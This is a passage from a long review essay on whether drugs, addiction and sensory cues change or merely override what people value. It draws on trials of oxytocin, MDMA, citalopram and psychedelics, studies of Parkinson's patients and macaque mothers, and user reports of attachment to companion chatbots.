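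Family can be a powerful incentive too. Pereira and Morrell cite evidence that wanting to care for a child can substantially reduce drug use in new mothers, and that treatments that strengthen the relationship between mother and baby generally help more mothers stop, many for the first time. *What does a dollar mean to you* suggests adding such social rewards to contingency management, but this is still a hypothesis.

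Medicines may also reduce the wanting. In 2025 Christian Hendershot and colleagues reported a small randomised trial of semaglutide, a diabetes and weight-loss drug, in people with alcohol use disorder. After about two months, those taking it craved alcohol less and drank less in a laboratory session than those on a placebo, although they did not drink on fewer days. Larger and longer trials are needed to show how much this helps patients. If a drug weakened patients' craving for alcohol without changing their affection for their families, that would be good evidence that the two are separate, but this trial did not measure affection.

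### New compulsions in patients with Parkinson's disease

People who take heroin may differ from other people before they start, which makes it hard to tell which differences the drug caused. This is less of a problem with Parkinson's patients, who take drugs on a doctor's advice to help them move. Many take dopamine agonists, which act directly on the brain's dopamine receptors.

According to Robinson and Berridge, up to 45% of patients on these drugs may develop strong new urges, which sometimes grow into compulsive gambling, shopping, eating or pursuit of sex. The disease itself is an unlikely cause, since unmedicated patients are less likely than other people to have such addictions.

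Some patients also take far more than their prescribed dose of L-dopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, and visit several neurologists to get it. They don't report liking the medicine more than other patients do. Brain scans show that when they look at pictures related to their addiction, L-dopa causes a larger release of dopamine than it does in other patients.

When doctors reduce or stop a dopamine agonist, the new urges usually weaken over weeks or months and often disappear. This doesn't happen in every patient, and stopping can be very hard because some patients become anxious, depressed or desperate for the drug as they come off it.

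These patients are the best evidence that a chemical can give someone a powerful motive that nothing in their life had prepared them for. A retired teacher who has never cared for gambling might lose his savings on slot machines within a year of his first prescription. The urge would usually go away after he stopped taking the drug, and he might then be horrified by what he had done to his wife. This suggests that the drug had overpowered his concern for her without removing it. But studies of these patients have counted compulsions and have rarely measured whether affection for a spouse changed during treatment.

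### Direct stimulation of the brain

Wireheading means stimulating one's own reward system directly instead of obtaining what normally triggers it. In 1954, James Olds and Peter Milner discovered that rats would press a lever for hours to stimulate their own brains through an implanted electrode, if the electrode was in the right place. Aryeh Routtenberg and Janet Lindy later gave hungry rats a short daily session with one lever for food and another for stimulation. Some rats spent so much of these sessions on stimulation that they starved.

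A few patients have done something similar. In 1972 the American psychiatrist Robert Heath described a young man who repeatedly pressed a button to stimulate his brain and protested when the staff took it away. Heath was trying to change the man's homosexuality, and the experiment is now notorious. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman with an electrode in her brain to relieve chronic pain. She stimulated herself for much of the day, neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she asked her relatives to take the device away, and later demanded it back.

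Berridge has questioned whether such patients felt great pleasure, since the published descriptions are mostly of urges to press again. The electrodes may have produced strong wanting but little liking.

There are too few cases to show how often people would behave like this. Many people with Parkinson's disease now live with implanted electrodes, but surgeons place these to control movement, and patients usually have little control over the settings. The woman with the dial shows that caring about one's family does not always prevent compulsive stimulation. Her requests to her relatives suggest that she still cared about something besides the stimulation while it was happening.

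### Whether addiction changes values or overrides them

Frankfurt described a person much like her in 1971. His unwilling addict wants the drug and also wants to stay away from it. He isn't neutral between these desires, because he wants the desire to stay away to be the one he acts on. When he takes the drug anyway, Frankfurt says, a force that is not fully his own moves him. A willing addict has the same craving but is happy to have it, and would try to renew it if it faded.

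Drugs override values if most addicted people are unwilling, and change values if most are willing or become willing over time. When the craving lifts, a value that the drug overrode should start to guide the person again, while one that the drug erased would have to form again.

In *Addiction: A Disorder of Choice* (2009), the psychologist Gene Heyman argued that addicted people make choices in the ordinary way. On any given evening, taking the drug may be the best option available, even though a year of doing so is worse than a year without it. His main evidence was that most people who become addicted to illegal drugs eventually stop, usually without treatment, and often because of their children, their money or their self-respect. People could hardly stop for their children's sake if the drug had erased their concern for them. But the surveys behind this argument are likely to miss people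 who are homeless, in prison or dead, so they may overstate how often such concerns lead people to stop.

Robinson and Berridge agree that addicted people make choices and respond to rewards and threats, but they think the word "compulsion" is fair because excessive wanting distorts those choices. They compare it to starvation, in which food dominates a person's thoughts and dreams. Few people can resist such an urge every time, even if they resist it many times. Suppose a mother feels five urges a day and has a 99% chance of resisting each one. If the chances are independent, her probability of getting through a 30-day month without relapsing is 0.99^150, or about 22%. An observer could infer very little from her relapse about how much she cares about her son.

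The philosopher Hanna Pickard doubts that any single account of addiction fits everyone. Her book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine* (2026) distinguishes being addicted from identifying as an addict. According to Publishers Weekly's review, she rejects the view that drugs flip a switch in the brain and make their use involuntary, and she holds that people's reasons for using them vary widely. Taking a drug may have become close to a value for someone who thinks of himself as an addict and whose friends all use it.

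The override account fits most of the evidence better, including the Parkinson's patients whose urges fade, the parents who stop for their children and the woman who gave her device to her relatives. But an overridden value can weaken later for ordinary reasons. A father who uses heroin for ten years misses most of the time with his son that would have deepened his attachment, and the son may want nothing more to do with him. The drug would then have indirectly changed what he cares about. And whether a drug displaces a mother's love or overrides it makes no difference to a child she leaves alone in a flat for the night.

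### Why people avoid drugs they know they would enjoy

Many people believe heroin would feel wonderful but don't want to try it. This is puzzling if people simply pursue as much reward as they can foresee.

Shard theory's explanation is that a drug can create a desire for itself only after someone has taken it. Until then, the person decides whether to take it based on what they already care about. A woman considering heroin thinks of her job and her sister, and sees that the drug would make her care less about both. Knowing how heroin acts on the brain does not make her crave it. Similarly, a mathematician might refuse a pill that would give him a false memory of proving a famous theorem, because he wants an actual proof.

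However, avoiding heroin is weak evidence against psychological hedonism, because heroin is illegal, expensive and dangerous, and a person who cared only about her own lifetime pleasure would have good reason to refuse it. When a drug is cheap and its harms seem distant, as with alcohol, many people take it. The experience machine is a better test because it removes the later misery, but it is only a thought experiment.

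The explanation also implies that this protection works mainly before the first dose. Someone who wants to stay as she is can refuse to begin, but only if she recognises the danger and is free to refuse. The soldiers in Vietnam had heroin all around them, and the Parkinson's patients were following medical advice. Many of them could not have known that the drug they were about to take might change what they wanted.

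## Trials of drugs that change social feeling and moral judgement

Addictive drugs mostly create a new desire that competes with what a person already cares about. The July 2022 objection about MDMA and soldiers' drugs concerns drugs that interfere more directly, by increasing or decreasing love and empathy.

A feeling that lasts a few hours, a changed judgement on a test and a lasting change in values each need separate evidence. Suppose a woman who rarely speaks to her sister takes MDMA one evening. She may feel tender towards her sister for a few hours, and if a researcher tested her that evening, she might judge a moral problem differently from usual. But she would have come to value her sister more only if she kept ringing her in the following months, even when it was a nuisance.

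### Oxytocin and trust

Oxytocin was an obvious drug to test on people because experiments had linked it to bonding in voles. In *Oxytocin increases trust in humans* (2005), Kosfeld, Heinrichs and colleagues gave male students in Zurich a nasal spray of either 24 international units of oxytocin or a placebo. Fifty minutes later the students played a game for real money. An investor and an anonymous trustee each start with 12 monetary units. The investor can send the trustee 0, 4, 8 or 12 units. The experimenters triple whatever he sends, so if he sends all 12, the trustee has 48. The trustee then returns as much as he likes, or nothing.

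Investors who had taken oxytocin sent 17% more on average than those on placebo. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin sent everything, compared with 6 of the 29 on placebo. Oxytocin made no difference when a random device replaced the trustee, which suggested that it affected trust rather than a general willingness to gamble. But trustees who had taken oxytocin returned no more money than other trustees. So even if the result was sound, the spray made men more willing to rely on a stranger but not more generous.

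The result was also statistically weak. The p-value was 0.029 on a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would have given about 0.058, above the usual limit of 0.05. Leng, Leng and Ludwig (2022) also point out in *Oxytocin—a social peptide?* that a significant effect in the trust game but not in the gamble doesn't show that the two effects differ, and a direct comparison found no significant difference.

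In 2020 Declerck, Boone and colleagues, including Ernst Fehr, the senior researcher on the original experiment, published a much larger replication, *Oxytocin and Trust*. They registered their predictions in advance and tested 677 men in Germany and Belgium with the same dose. Some of the men first sat round a table in groups of eight, much as the Zurich students had. The team expected oxytocin to increase trust most among these men, but it had no effect on them. The others sat in private cubicles and never met. Oxytocin did seem to increase trust among those of them who had scored low on a trust questionnaire two weeks earlier, but the team had not predicted this.

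The later evidence conflicts. Charlotte Kroll and colleagues repeated the experiment with 211 people and found no effect. They then combined their data with part of the 2020 data, giving a sample of 532 people, and concluded that any effect was too small to interest most laboratories. They also found no sign that the effect depended on how trusting people were to begin with. But in August 2026, Vogt, Bengart and colleagues reported a registered test of whether oxytocin's effect depends on initial trust, in *Oxytocin increases trust in men low in dispositional trust*. They recruited 359 distrustful men, who never met one another. The men who took oxytocin sent about 15% more money than those on placebo.

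This is better evidence than the 2005 result, because the team had a larger sample and predicted the effect in advance. However, three of the four researchers had also worked on the 2020 replication, so a different laboratory should repeat the test. The University of Zurich's *Oxytocin Selectively Boosts Trust* reports that the team doesn't yet know why the effect occurs. Oxytocin might make distrustful men expect more cooperation or fear being cheated less, but neither would mean that they cared more about the stranger.

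Researchers also disagree about whether the spray reaches the brain in useful amounts. Leng and colleagues note that 24 units is close to the total amount of oxytocin stored in the human pituitary gland. Much of the dose enters the blood, so some of its effects on the brain could be responses to changes elsewhere in the body.

Most experiments with the spray have been too small to settle such questions. Quintana (2020), in *Most oxytocin administration studies are statistically underpowered*, examined 107 of them and found that their average statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size, was 12.2%. A typical study would therefore probably have missed such an effect. Small studies that do find an effect also tend to overestimate it. According to *Advances in the field of intranasal oxytocin research*, reliably detecting a small effect (0.2 standard deviations) with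 an ordinary two-sided test takes 394 people in each group, whereas the original experiment had 29.

In a large trial described by Leng and colleagues, Linmarie Sikich's team gave 250 autistic children and adolescents either oxytocin or a placebo every day for 24 weeks. They found no benefit on any measure of social functioning. Autistic children may respond differently from other people, but the trial does not support the idea that regular oxytocin gradually makes people more sociable.

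### MDMA and empathy

MDMA has a better-supported effect on feeling. Many of the trials use a test in which volunteers look at photographs of people in emotional situations, say what each person is feeling, and rate how much they feel for that person. *A meta-analytic analysis of the acute effects of MDMA on empathy* (Peled-Avron, Aday and colleagues, 2025) combined four placebo-controlled trials of this test, with 102 volunteers. MDMA raised ratings of feeling for the person by 0.29 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person on MDMA would score higher than about 61% of people on placebo. MDMA didn't make volunteers more accurate about what the person was feeling.

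In nine trials with 294 volunteers, MDMA made people less accurate at recognising fear in photographs of faces, by 0.24 standard deviations. They were also less accurate at recognising anger, but those results varied widely between trials and showed signs of publication bias. Someone on MDMA could therefore feel close to a friend but be less likely to notice that the friend was frightened.

There is less evidence on generosity. *Examining associations between MDMA/ecstasy and classic psychedelic use and impairments* describes a trial by Cédric Hysek and colleagues in which MDMA made men less competitive and more concerned for others. In 2015 Matthew Kirkpatrick and colleagues had 32 volunteers choose whether they or someone else would receive money. MDMA made them slightly more generous, but whether a friend or a stranger benefited depended on the dose. *Psychostimulants and social behaviors*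 reports evidence that MDMA's social effects depend partly on whether the experiment takes place in a social setting.

MDMA is easy to recognise, so volunteers often know whether they have taken it. In a 2023 trial of MDMA with psychotherapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, about 94% of the patients on MDMA and 75% of those on placebo guessed correctly. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration raised this problem before the agency declined to approve the treatment in August 2024. Such guesses can affect how volunteers rate their own empathy, and one safeguard is to compare MDMA with another noticeable drug. In a 2014 trial, volunteers felt more empathy for people in happy situations after MDMA but not after methylphenidate (Ritalin), which makes it less likely that the effect comes only from feeling drugged.

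The main effects of MDMA fade within several hours, and the trials in the meta-analysis tested single doses in healthy people. The trials in post-traumatic stress disorder followed patients for longer, but their main measure was symptoms. If a veteran becomes more affectionate with his wife once his nightmares stop, the treatment may have let him act on love he already felt. *Therapeutic modulation of empathy*, a review from March 2026, concludes that drugs have small to moderate effects on empathy, which don't last long outside structured therapy.

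### Serotonin, dopamine and willingness to harm

The neuroscientist Molly Crockett and her colleagues reported in 2010 that a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that increases the action of serotonin, changed people's moral judgements. Volunteers who had taken it were less willing to approve of harming one person to save several, for instance by pushing a man in front of a runaway train. *Normal Human Variation* stresses that these were imaginary dilemmas on which people often disagree even without a drug, so the answers are weak evidence of what anyone would do.

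In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm*, Crockett, Siegel and colleagues (2015) used real money and real electric shocks. The 175 volunteers took citalopram, levodopa (L-dopa, a Parkinson's drug) or a placebo. They could earn more by accepting extra shocks, sometimes for themselves and sometimes for a stranger in another room.

Volunteers on placebo gave up about 35 pence to spare themselves a shock and 44 pence to spare the stranger one. Those on citalopram gave up about 60 and 73 pence. The drug raised both amounts in almost the same proportion, so volunteers gave up about 1.26 times as much for the stranger as for themselves on placebo and about 1.22 times as much on citalopram. Citalopram seems to have made people more reluctant to cause pain to anyone, including themselves, rather than kinder to others in particular.

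Other research on serotonin fits this reading. People normally slow down or hold back when they expect something bad to happen. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* reports that modestly lowering serotonin removes this hesitation. Citalopram may strengthen it, which would lead people to give fewer shocks without caring more about the person receiving them.

Levodopa had a more specific effect. It removed the extra reluctance that people usually show when the pain is someone else's, which comes closer to reducing concern for others with a pill. But volunteers took one dose and made choices about an anonymous stranger's brief pain, so the result doesn't show that anyone on levodopa cares less about a wife or a son.

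Many people take antidepressants for years, and long-term use could have effects that a single dose does not. In 2017 Guy Goodwin and colleagues surveyed 669 depressed patients on antidepressants, and 46% reported that their emotions felt blunted. Some patients with blunting say they feel less for their families. Depression can also blunt emotions, and blunting was more common in patients who were still depressed, so the survey can't show how much of it the drugs caused. On Frankfurt's view, a patient whose emotions are blunted has not necessarily stopped caring.

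### Psychedelics, personality and belief

Psychedelics such as psilocybin, the active ingredient in magic mushrooms, are the strongest candidates for a lasting effect. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported on 52 volunteers who had taken a high dose. Openness, a personality trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas, increased in those who had a mystical experience during the session, and it was still higher more than a year later. But researchers can't randomly assign mystical experiences, so the volunteers who had one may already have been readier to change.

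A trial with a comparison group assigned 59 patients with depression to psilocybin or to escitalopram, an antidepressant closely related to citalopram, and gave both groups psychological support. Brandon Weiss and colleagues later analysed the patients' personality questionnaires. After six weeks, openness had risen in both groups, and personality changes did not differ significantly between them. Patients may become more curious as their depression lifts, whichever drug they take.

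Some people also report changes in what they believe exists. *Navigating groundlessness* cites several studies in which people moved away from physicalism, the view that physical processes can explain everything. In one survey of people who had taken DMT, a short-acting psychedelic, half of those who had been atheists said they no longer were. The respondents were recalling an experience they had chosen and thought worth reporting, so the true proportion is probably lower.

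A new belief can change how someone behaves without changing what they value. The same paper cites evidence that a single psychedelic experience can lead people to attribute consciousness to more living and non-living things. A man who comes to believe that trees can suffer may refuse to cut one down because he has always cared about suffering. His values would have changed only if he now cared about trees for reasons that didn't follow from what he cared about before.

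There is less evidence that these drugs change political views. In 2018 Taylor Lyons and Robin Carhart-Harris found that depressed patients held less authoritarian views after psilocybin, but only seven patients took it, and they were not randomly assigned. *Effects of psychedelic use on authoritarian attitudes revisited*, from May 2026, suggests that the direction of such changes depends at least partly on context. If so, the same drug might make one person more liberal at a retreat and another more devout in a church.

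Patients' expectations are a particular problem in these trials. According to *Expectations and Motivations for Participation in Clinical Trials Utilizing Psychedelics* (2026), the drugs' effects are so obvious that most patients realise what they have taken. In the trial comparing psilocybin with the antidepressant escitalopram, patients expected about 54% improvement from psilocybin and 28% from escitalopram. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* reports that psilocybin's advantage disappeared when researchers adjusted for these expectations. Disappointment in the escitalopram group probably explains this better than hope in the psilocybin group, since higher hopes for psilocybin did not predict a better result from it.

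Volunteers may also arrive expecting their outlook to change. In *Motivation and retrospective appraisal of psychedelic study participation*, 21% of healthy volunteers expected personal development or insight, and 13% expected to broaden their horizons. Someone who hopes to become more open could easily report being more open a month later, even if they haven't changed. Asking relatives or colleagues who don't know which drug the person took would help check these reports.

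### Whether drugs make soldiers pitiless

Armies have used stimulants to change soldiers' mood as well as to keep them awake. Manufacturers supplied the German army and air force with some 35 million tablets of methamphetamine and a similar product for the campaign in western Europe in 1940, and British and American forces used amphetamine. The historian Nicolas Rasmussen found in 2011 that amphetamine had shown little advantage over caffeine against fatigue in Allied tests, and that the services valued it largely because it lifted men's mood and made them more confident and aggressive.

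A soldier who fights aggressively on amphetamine may still care about other people. The drug may make him less afraid, or less tired of a fight he already believes in. His aggression may also come from having weapons, orders, comrades to protect and months of training in how to kill. MDMA is a derivative of amphetamine but is not generally thought to make people pitiless, so chemical similarity between drugs is a poor guide to how they affect concern for others.

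The best-known modern case shows how hard it is to tell whether a drug is to blame. In April 2002 two American pilots, who had taken dextroamphetamine to stay alert, bombed Canadian soldiers training at night near Kandahar and killed four of them. The pilots' lawyers said the pills had impaired their judgement, while the Air Force blamed the pilots. The pilots said they thought they were under attack, so even if the drug contributed, it would have done so by distorting their beliefs or making them impatient, not by making them indifferent to the deaths of allies.

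Former child soldiers in Sierra Leone say that commanders gave them cocaine and other drugs before attacks, and some say they felt nothing when they killed. These accounts fit the claim better, but the commanders also abducted children, beat them and forced some to kill people they knew. Any of this could numb a child, and there was no comparison group of children who went through it without the drugs.

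No trial seems to separate loss of concern for others from the effects of wakefulness, reduced fear and training. Crockett's task could do this if researchers gave well-rested soldiers amphetamine, caffeine or a placebo and had them trade money against shocks for themselves and for a stranger. If amphetamine reduced the amount they would give up to spare the stranger, but not the amount they would give up to spare themselves, it would have weakened concern and not just caution. The levodopa result is a reason to take this possibility seriously, because amphetamine also increases dopamine activity. At present, the claim that drugs make soldiers pitiless is based mostly on what soldiers did while taking them.

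### Consent to a treatment that may alter values

Patients normally consent to a treatment by weighing its risks and benefits against what they care about. If the treatment might change what they care about, it isn't obvious whether their values before or after it should count. A devout man might take psilocybin for depression, recover, lose his faith and be glad of it. That doesn't settle whether he was right to take the drug, because the drug may have made him glad. Before the treatment, he might have preferred staying depressed to losing his faith.

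In 2021 the ethicists William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued that doctors should tell patients explicitly that psilocybin may change their personality and values. Others find it strange to set a special standard for drugs, because people also have children, emigrate and spend years in psychotherapy, all of which can change what they care about, and they are still considered able to consent. Refusing treatment can also put a person's values at risk, since someone with severe depression may neglect the people they love.

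However, a person can usually stop and reconsider as parenthood or therapy changes him, but not halfway through a dose of psilocybin. He may also be unusually open to influence while on the drug. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics* reports that more suggestible patients benefited more from psilocybin, but not from escitalopram. A patient who agrees to take the drug hasn't agreed to adopt his therapist's religion or politics, so therapists have a duty to keep these out of the treatment.

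The philosophers Brian Earp and Julian Savulescu argued in *Love Drugs* (2020) that some couples might take MDMA with counselling to strengthen a relationship they both want to keep. On Frankfurt's view, this could support the couple's values by bringing their feelings into line with what they already care about. But it could also help to keep someone with a partner who mistreats her. In the trials, MDMA increased warmth and made fear and anger harder to recognise, so it is a poor choice for someone deciding whether to stay.

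The philosophers John Harris and Sarah Chan objected to the idea that drugs like citalopram could improve people morally. They gave the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who overpowered a terrorist on an airliner in 2009, and asked whether he would have done so if he had been more averse to harming others. *Normal Human Variation* replies that the other passengers held back out of fear, not because they thought it wrong to stop the terrorist, and that reluctance to harm the innocent need not extend to attackers. The reply is fair, but Crockett later found that citalopram also makes people avoid their own pain, which gives the objection some force because Schuringa burned his hands when he intervened.

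Consent is weakest in the military. The form that American pilots signed before taking dextroamphetamine described taking the drug as voluntary, but allowed commanders to ground pilots who refused. Civilians who worry about what a drug might do to their values can decline it with much milder consequences.

### Which changes the trials establish

The trials show that a drug can change social feeling for a few hours, most clearly MDMA, and that a single dose of citalopram or levodopa can change judgements on a test. They don't show that any of these drugs lastingly changes what a person values. The lack of such a finding is weak evidence that values are robust, because hardly anyone has run a trial that could detect a lasting change.

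A suitable trial would compare the drug with another that feels similar and follow volunteers for at least a year. Researchers would record how much time and money each volunteer gave to particular people, for example by counting phone calls to a sister. They would also ask relatives who didn't know which drug the volunteer had taken about the volunteer's behaviour.

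## How far caring depends on sensory cues

Sights, sounds, smells and textures raise the same worry about caring as drugs do. If a soft texture or a pair of large eyes can make someone feel tender, perhaps caring is only a response to such cues and would follow them anywhere. This worry combines three claims:

- **Cues start caring.** The girl might never have come to love her grandmother without her voice and touch.
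- **Cues sustain caring.** The girl's love might fade if she could no longer see or hear her grandmother, or if the sight of her no longer stirred any feeling.
- **Cues are what people care about.** The girl might want only the voice and the smell of soup, and be just as happy with anything else that supplied them.

Any of these could be true without the others. For example, a man may have first noticed his wife because of her red coat and still love her decades after the coat is gone.

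### Baby-like features

In 1943 Konrad Lorenz proposed that a large head, a high forehead, big eyes and round cheeks make adults want to look after a baby. He called this set of features the baby schema. *Lorenz's classic 'baby schema'* points out that he relied on his own impressions rather than measurements. Later researchers measured 14 features in photographs of infants and found that people rated faces cuter when they had large eyes, a large forehead and otherwise short, narrow features. Melanie Glocker and colleagues then altered photographs of babies to exaggerate or reduce these features. Adults found the exaggerated faces cuter and said they felt more motivated to care for those babies.

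The response to babyish features begins early in life and extends to the faces of other species. *Baby schema in human and animal faces induces cuteness perception* (Borgi, Cogliati-Dezza and colleagues, 2014) reports it in children aged 3 to 6 who looked at altered pictures of people, dogs and cats. This may help explain why people start caring for dogs, which Hamilton's rule does not explain.

When adults rate a photograph of a child, they record a first impulse towards a stranger, and learning about the child can change that impulse. *Personality descriptions influence perceived cuteness of children and nurturing motivation toward them* found that adults' responses depend partly on what they hear about a child. The same paper cites evidence that mothers respond less to babies with a cleft lip. The baby's appearance may be one reason, but these mothers also have to cope with feeding problems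 and the prospect of surgery.

Parents' love can't depend on baby-like features for long. A ten-year-old has lost most of them, but his parents usually love him no less than they did when he was a baby.

### How brothers and sisters recognise each other

Hamilton's rule assumes that a sister can tell who her brother is. In 2007 Debra Lieberman, John Tooby and Leda Cosmides proposed that people unconsciously estimate kinship from two cues: seeing their mother care for a newborn, and living with another child for years while growing up. The researchers asked participants how much they helped each sibling and how disgusting they found the idea of sex with that sibling.

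Only an older child can see the mother nurse a new baby. Among people who had seen this, the number of years they had lived with the younger sibling made little difference to their answers about helping or sexual aversion. Younger siblings can't have had this cue about an older brother or sister, and their answers did depend on the number of years. This shared pattern suggests that the same estimate of kinship influences both helping and sexual aversion.

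Other work gives the idea some support. *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families* reports that, in families with half-siblings or step-siblings, living together influences sibling relationships more than genetic relatedness does. It also cites experiments in which people were kinder to faces altered to look like relatives. But *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* found that years of living together predicted disgust at incest only for same-sex siblings, and the sample was too small to determine why.

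The best-known evidence comes from Israeli kibbutzim, where unrelated children used to grow up together in small same-age groups. In 1971 Joseph Shepher reported that only 14 of 2,769 marriages among people raised on kibbutzim were between members of the same group. He concluded that growing up together had made group members sexually uninterested in each other, as if they were siblings.

That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many such marriages to expect. If a woman chose a husband at random from 1,000 men, six of whom had grown up in her group, she would have a 0.6% chance of marrying one of the six, which is close to the 0.5% Shepher found. The expected figure should be higher because people are more likely to marry someone they know, but young people also met many others during military service, and women often married older men. In 2009 Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed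 people who had grown up in these groups, and many recalled being attracted to other members. Lieberman and Thalma Lobel replied in 2012 with a survey in which people who had lived together longer reported stronger sexual aversion and more willingness to help.

The willingness to help is more relevant to caring than the marriages are. It suggests that years of sharing a home can lead people to care about each other like siblings even when they know they are unrelated. However, the survey can't separate the effect of an innate cue from that of friendship, since people who grow up together also have more time to become friends.

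*Is There a Sensitive Period in Human Incest Avoidance?* explains why it is difficult to test whether the first years matter most. Someone who lived with a younger sibling from the start has usually also seen their mother with the newborn, so the effects of the two cues are hard to separate.

### Macaque mothers and soft toys

Harlow's infant monkeys became attached to soft cloth figures. Margaret Livingstone, a neurobiologist who studies vision, later saw something similar in mothers. In 2013 one of her macaques, Venus, gave birth to a stillborn infant. Livingstone took the body away on veterinary advice, and Venus became distressed. In an interview with Harvard Medical School, Livingstone said that Venus calmed down as soon as she got a stuffed mouse, and was still holding it the next day. The laboratory then began offering a toy to every mother whose infant it took away for research.

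Livingstone's 2022 paper, "Triggers for mother love", describes eight observations of five monkey mothers. Three of the mothers, across five births, took a soft toy and carried it for weeks or months, mostly held to the chest, and sometimes groomed it. The other two ignored the toys and showed no distress at losing their infants. One mother chose a stuffed animal over a hard pink doll, and another chose one over a hard rubber toy. One mother took a toy the morning she gave birth and kept it when staff tried to return her infant later that day.

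Livingstone concluded that a new mother bonds with the first soft thing she holds and only later learns what her baby looks like. According to Livingstone's abstract, reprinted by Bownds (2022), even a brief attachment can outweigh sights and sounds that indicate a more suitable target.

The evidence for this is thin. The claim that softness matters rests on two choices between toys that also differed in other ways. Only one case involves a mother refusing an infant, and that infant may have smelled of the people who had handled it. If she did prefer the toy, softness can't explain why, because a baby macaque is soft too. She would then have become attached to that particular toy, much as a chick becomes attached to the box it saw first. So a crude cue may have started the bond, but she did not accept everything that supplied the cue.

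The paper also drew strong ethical criticism. *Triggers for better science* (2022), a letter from 260 people working on animal behaviour and welfare, condemned the separation of mothers from infants and said the research was poor and taught nothing new. The journal declined to publish the letter. CBS News' *Harvard study on monkeys reignites ethical debate over animal testing* quotes a critic who thought Livingstone could have studied wild macaques whose infants had died naturally. Such observations would also have shown whether mothers cling to soft objects outside a laboratory. Harvard defended the work, saying it might help women after a miscarriage or stillbirth, and Livingstone said that opponents of all animal research had demonised her. In 2023, more than 380 scientists, doctors and academics asked the US National Institutes of Health to stop funding such experiments, according to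 *More Than 380 Scientists Call for an End to Funding* (2023), from Harvard Law School's Animal Law & Policy Clinic.

### Bonds with chatbots

Adults can also bond with someone or something they have never touched. People have fallen in love by letter for centuries, and some now become attached to chatbots.

In 2022 Linnea Laestadius and colleagues published an analysis of online posts by users of Replika, a companion chatbot. Some had become emotionally dependent on it, and some felt it had needs and feelings that they had to look after. In 2024 Jaime Banks described how users of another companion app, Soulmate, reacted when it shut down. For some, it was like the death of someone they loved, while others were hardly affected. Some tried to rebuild their companion on a different service.

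These users chose to write about their experiences, so their accounts don't show how common such bonds are. Replika also has an animated figure and can speak, so not all users relied on text alone. But they relied mostly on words on a screen, without touch, smell or a living face, so adults don't seem to need any of those cues to start a bond.

Yet words can convey a lot even with few sensory cues. A message asking how a job interview went suggests that somebody remembers and is interested. On Byrnes's model, an adult who has spent years among people could react to that suggestion through concepts she has already learned. A newborn has no such concepts, so he probably needs voices, faces and touch much more.

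It is also unclear what the users who rebuilt their companions cared about. They may have wanted the conversations and been satisfied with any program that supplied them, or they may have believed they were bringing back the same companion. Banks's participants differed so much that each explanation may be true of some of them.

### Infants born blind or deaf

Babies can become attached to their mothers without being able to see them. In the 1960s and 1970s, the American psychoanalyst Selma Fraiberg followed ten babies who were blind from birth but otherwise healthy. They came to prefer their mothers and to protest when their mothers left, although some of this behaviour developed late. The babies evidently relied on voices and touch instead of faces.

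The parents had more trouble than the babies. A blind baby doesn't look back at his mother, smiles less often and may go still when listening hard, which can seem like a lack of interest. Fraiberg noticed that the babies' hands were expressive when their faces were not, and she taught parents to watch their babies' hands. Some parents then felt much closer to their children. This help makes the babies' attachment harder to interpret, because other blind infants may not have had anyone to explain their behaviour to their parents.

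Most deaf children have hearing parents, who usually can't sign at first. In 1990 Amy Lederberg and Caryl Mobley found that deaf and hard-of-hearing toddlers with hearing mothers were about as likely to be securely attached as hearing toddlers, even though communication was more difficult.

So attachment can form without sight or without hearing, as long as someone responds to the child in ways the child can detect. These studies measured attachment, not concern, so they don't settle whether blind children come to care less about others.

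### Empathy in people who cannot feel pain

In Byrnes's model, the girl's reaction to her grandmother's fall depends on what the girl felt when she hurt herself in the past. A few people are born unable to feel pain, so they are a useful test of how much sympathy depends on memories of pain.

Nicolas Danziger and colleagues reported in 2006 that these patients tended to underestimate how much an injury would hurt when they couldn't see or hear the victim's reaction. But the patients judged pain from people's faces about as well as others did. Danziger's team later scanned patients' brains. According to *Walking a fine line*, seeing other people in pain activated the anterior insula and the anterior mid-cingulate cortex in both patients and healthy people. These two regions are involved in the emotional side of pain. Responses in some other regions were stronger in patients who scored higher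 on an empathy questionnaire.

According to *Pain suffering and the self*, people born unable to feel pain are distressed by pictures of injured bodies. People born without a limb also respond to pictures of that limb being hurt, but only in brain regions involved in emotional empathy.

These findings count against the theory that a person can sympathise only with sensations they have had. They don't refute Byrnes's broader theory, because the patients have known fear, grief, disappointment and perhaps the misery of a fever, and could have learned from these what it is to suffer.

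An experiment with healthy people supports the same conclusion. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain*, researchers used a placebo gel to make the right hands of 45 volunteers less sensitive to pain. The volunteers felt no less empathy for people with painful right hands than for people with painful left hands.

*Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* seems to conflict with this. It found that people whose spinal cords had been completely severed at chest level scored lower than healthy people on questionnaires about concern for others and seeing things from their point of view. But many people with such injuries live with constant pain, and the participants who did were less inclined to respond helpfully. Their own pain may have left them less attention for other people's pain.

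### When a familiar face no longer feels familiar

The Capgras delusion is the belief that a near-identical impostor has replaced someone, usually a close relative. *Capgras syndrome* (Hirstein and Ramachandran, 1997) describes DS, a 30-year-old Brazilian man who developed the delusion after a traffic accident left him in a coma for three weeks. He was alert and fairly intelligent. He said of the man who had brought him to the laboratory, "He's a nice guy, but he isn't my father, Doctor," though he agreed that the man looked exactly like his father.

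In 1990 Hadyn Ellis and Andrew Young proposed that Capgras is the reverse of prosopagnosia, in which people can't recognise familiar faces, usually because of brain damage. Some people with prosopagnosia still sweat slightly more at the sight of a familiar face than at a stranger's, so part of the brain must still distinguish the two. This suggested that one process identifies a familiar person and another produces the feeling that normally comes with seeing them. In prosopagnosia, damage to the first can leave the second working. Ellis and Young suggested that in Capgras identification still works but the feeling is missing. A patient sees his father's face, doesn't get the feeling he expects, and concludes that the man must be somebody else.

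Ellis and Lewis (2001) describe an earlier theory in which one brain pathway recognises a face and another produces the feeling that goes with it. Nora Breen and colleagues objected that the second pathway mainly guides movement. They proposed that a single system recognises the face and that the process divides only afterwards.

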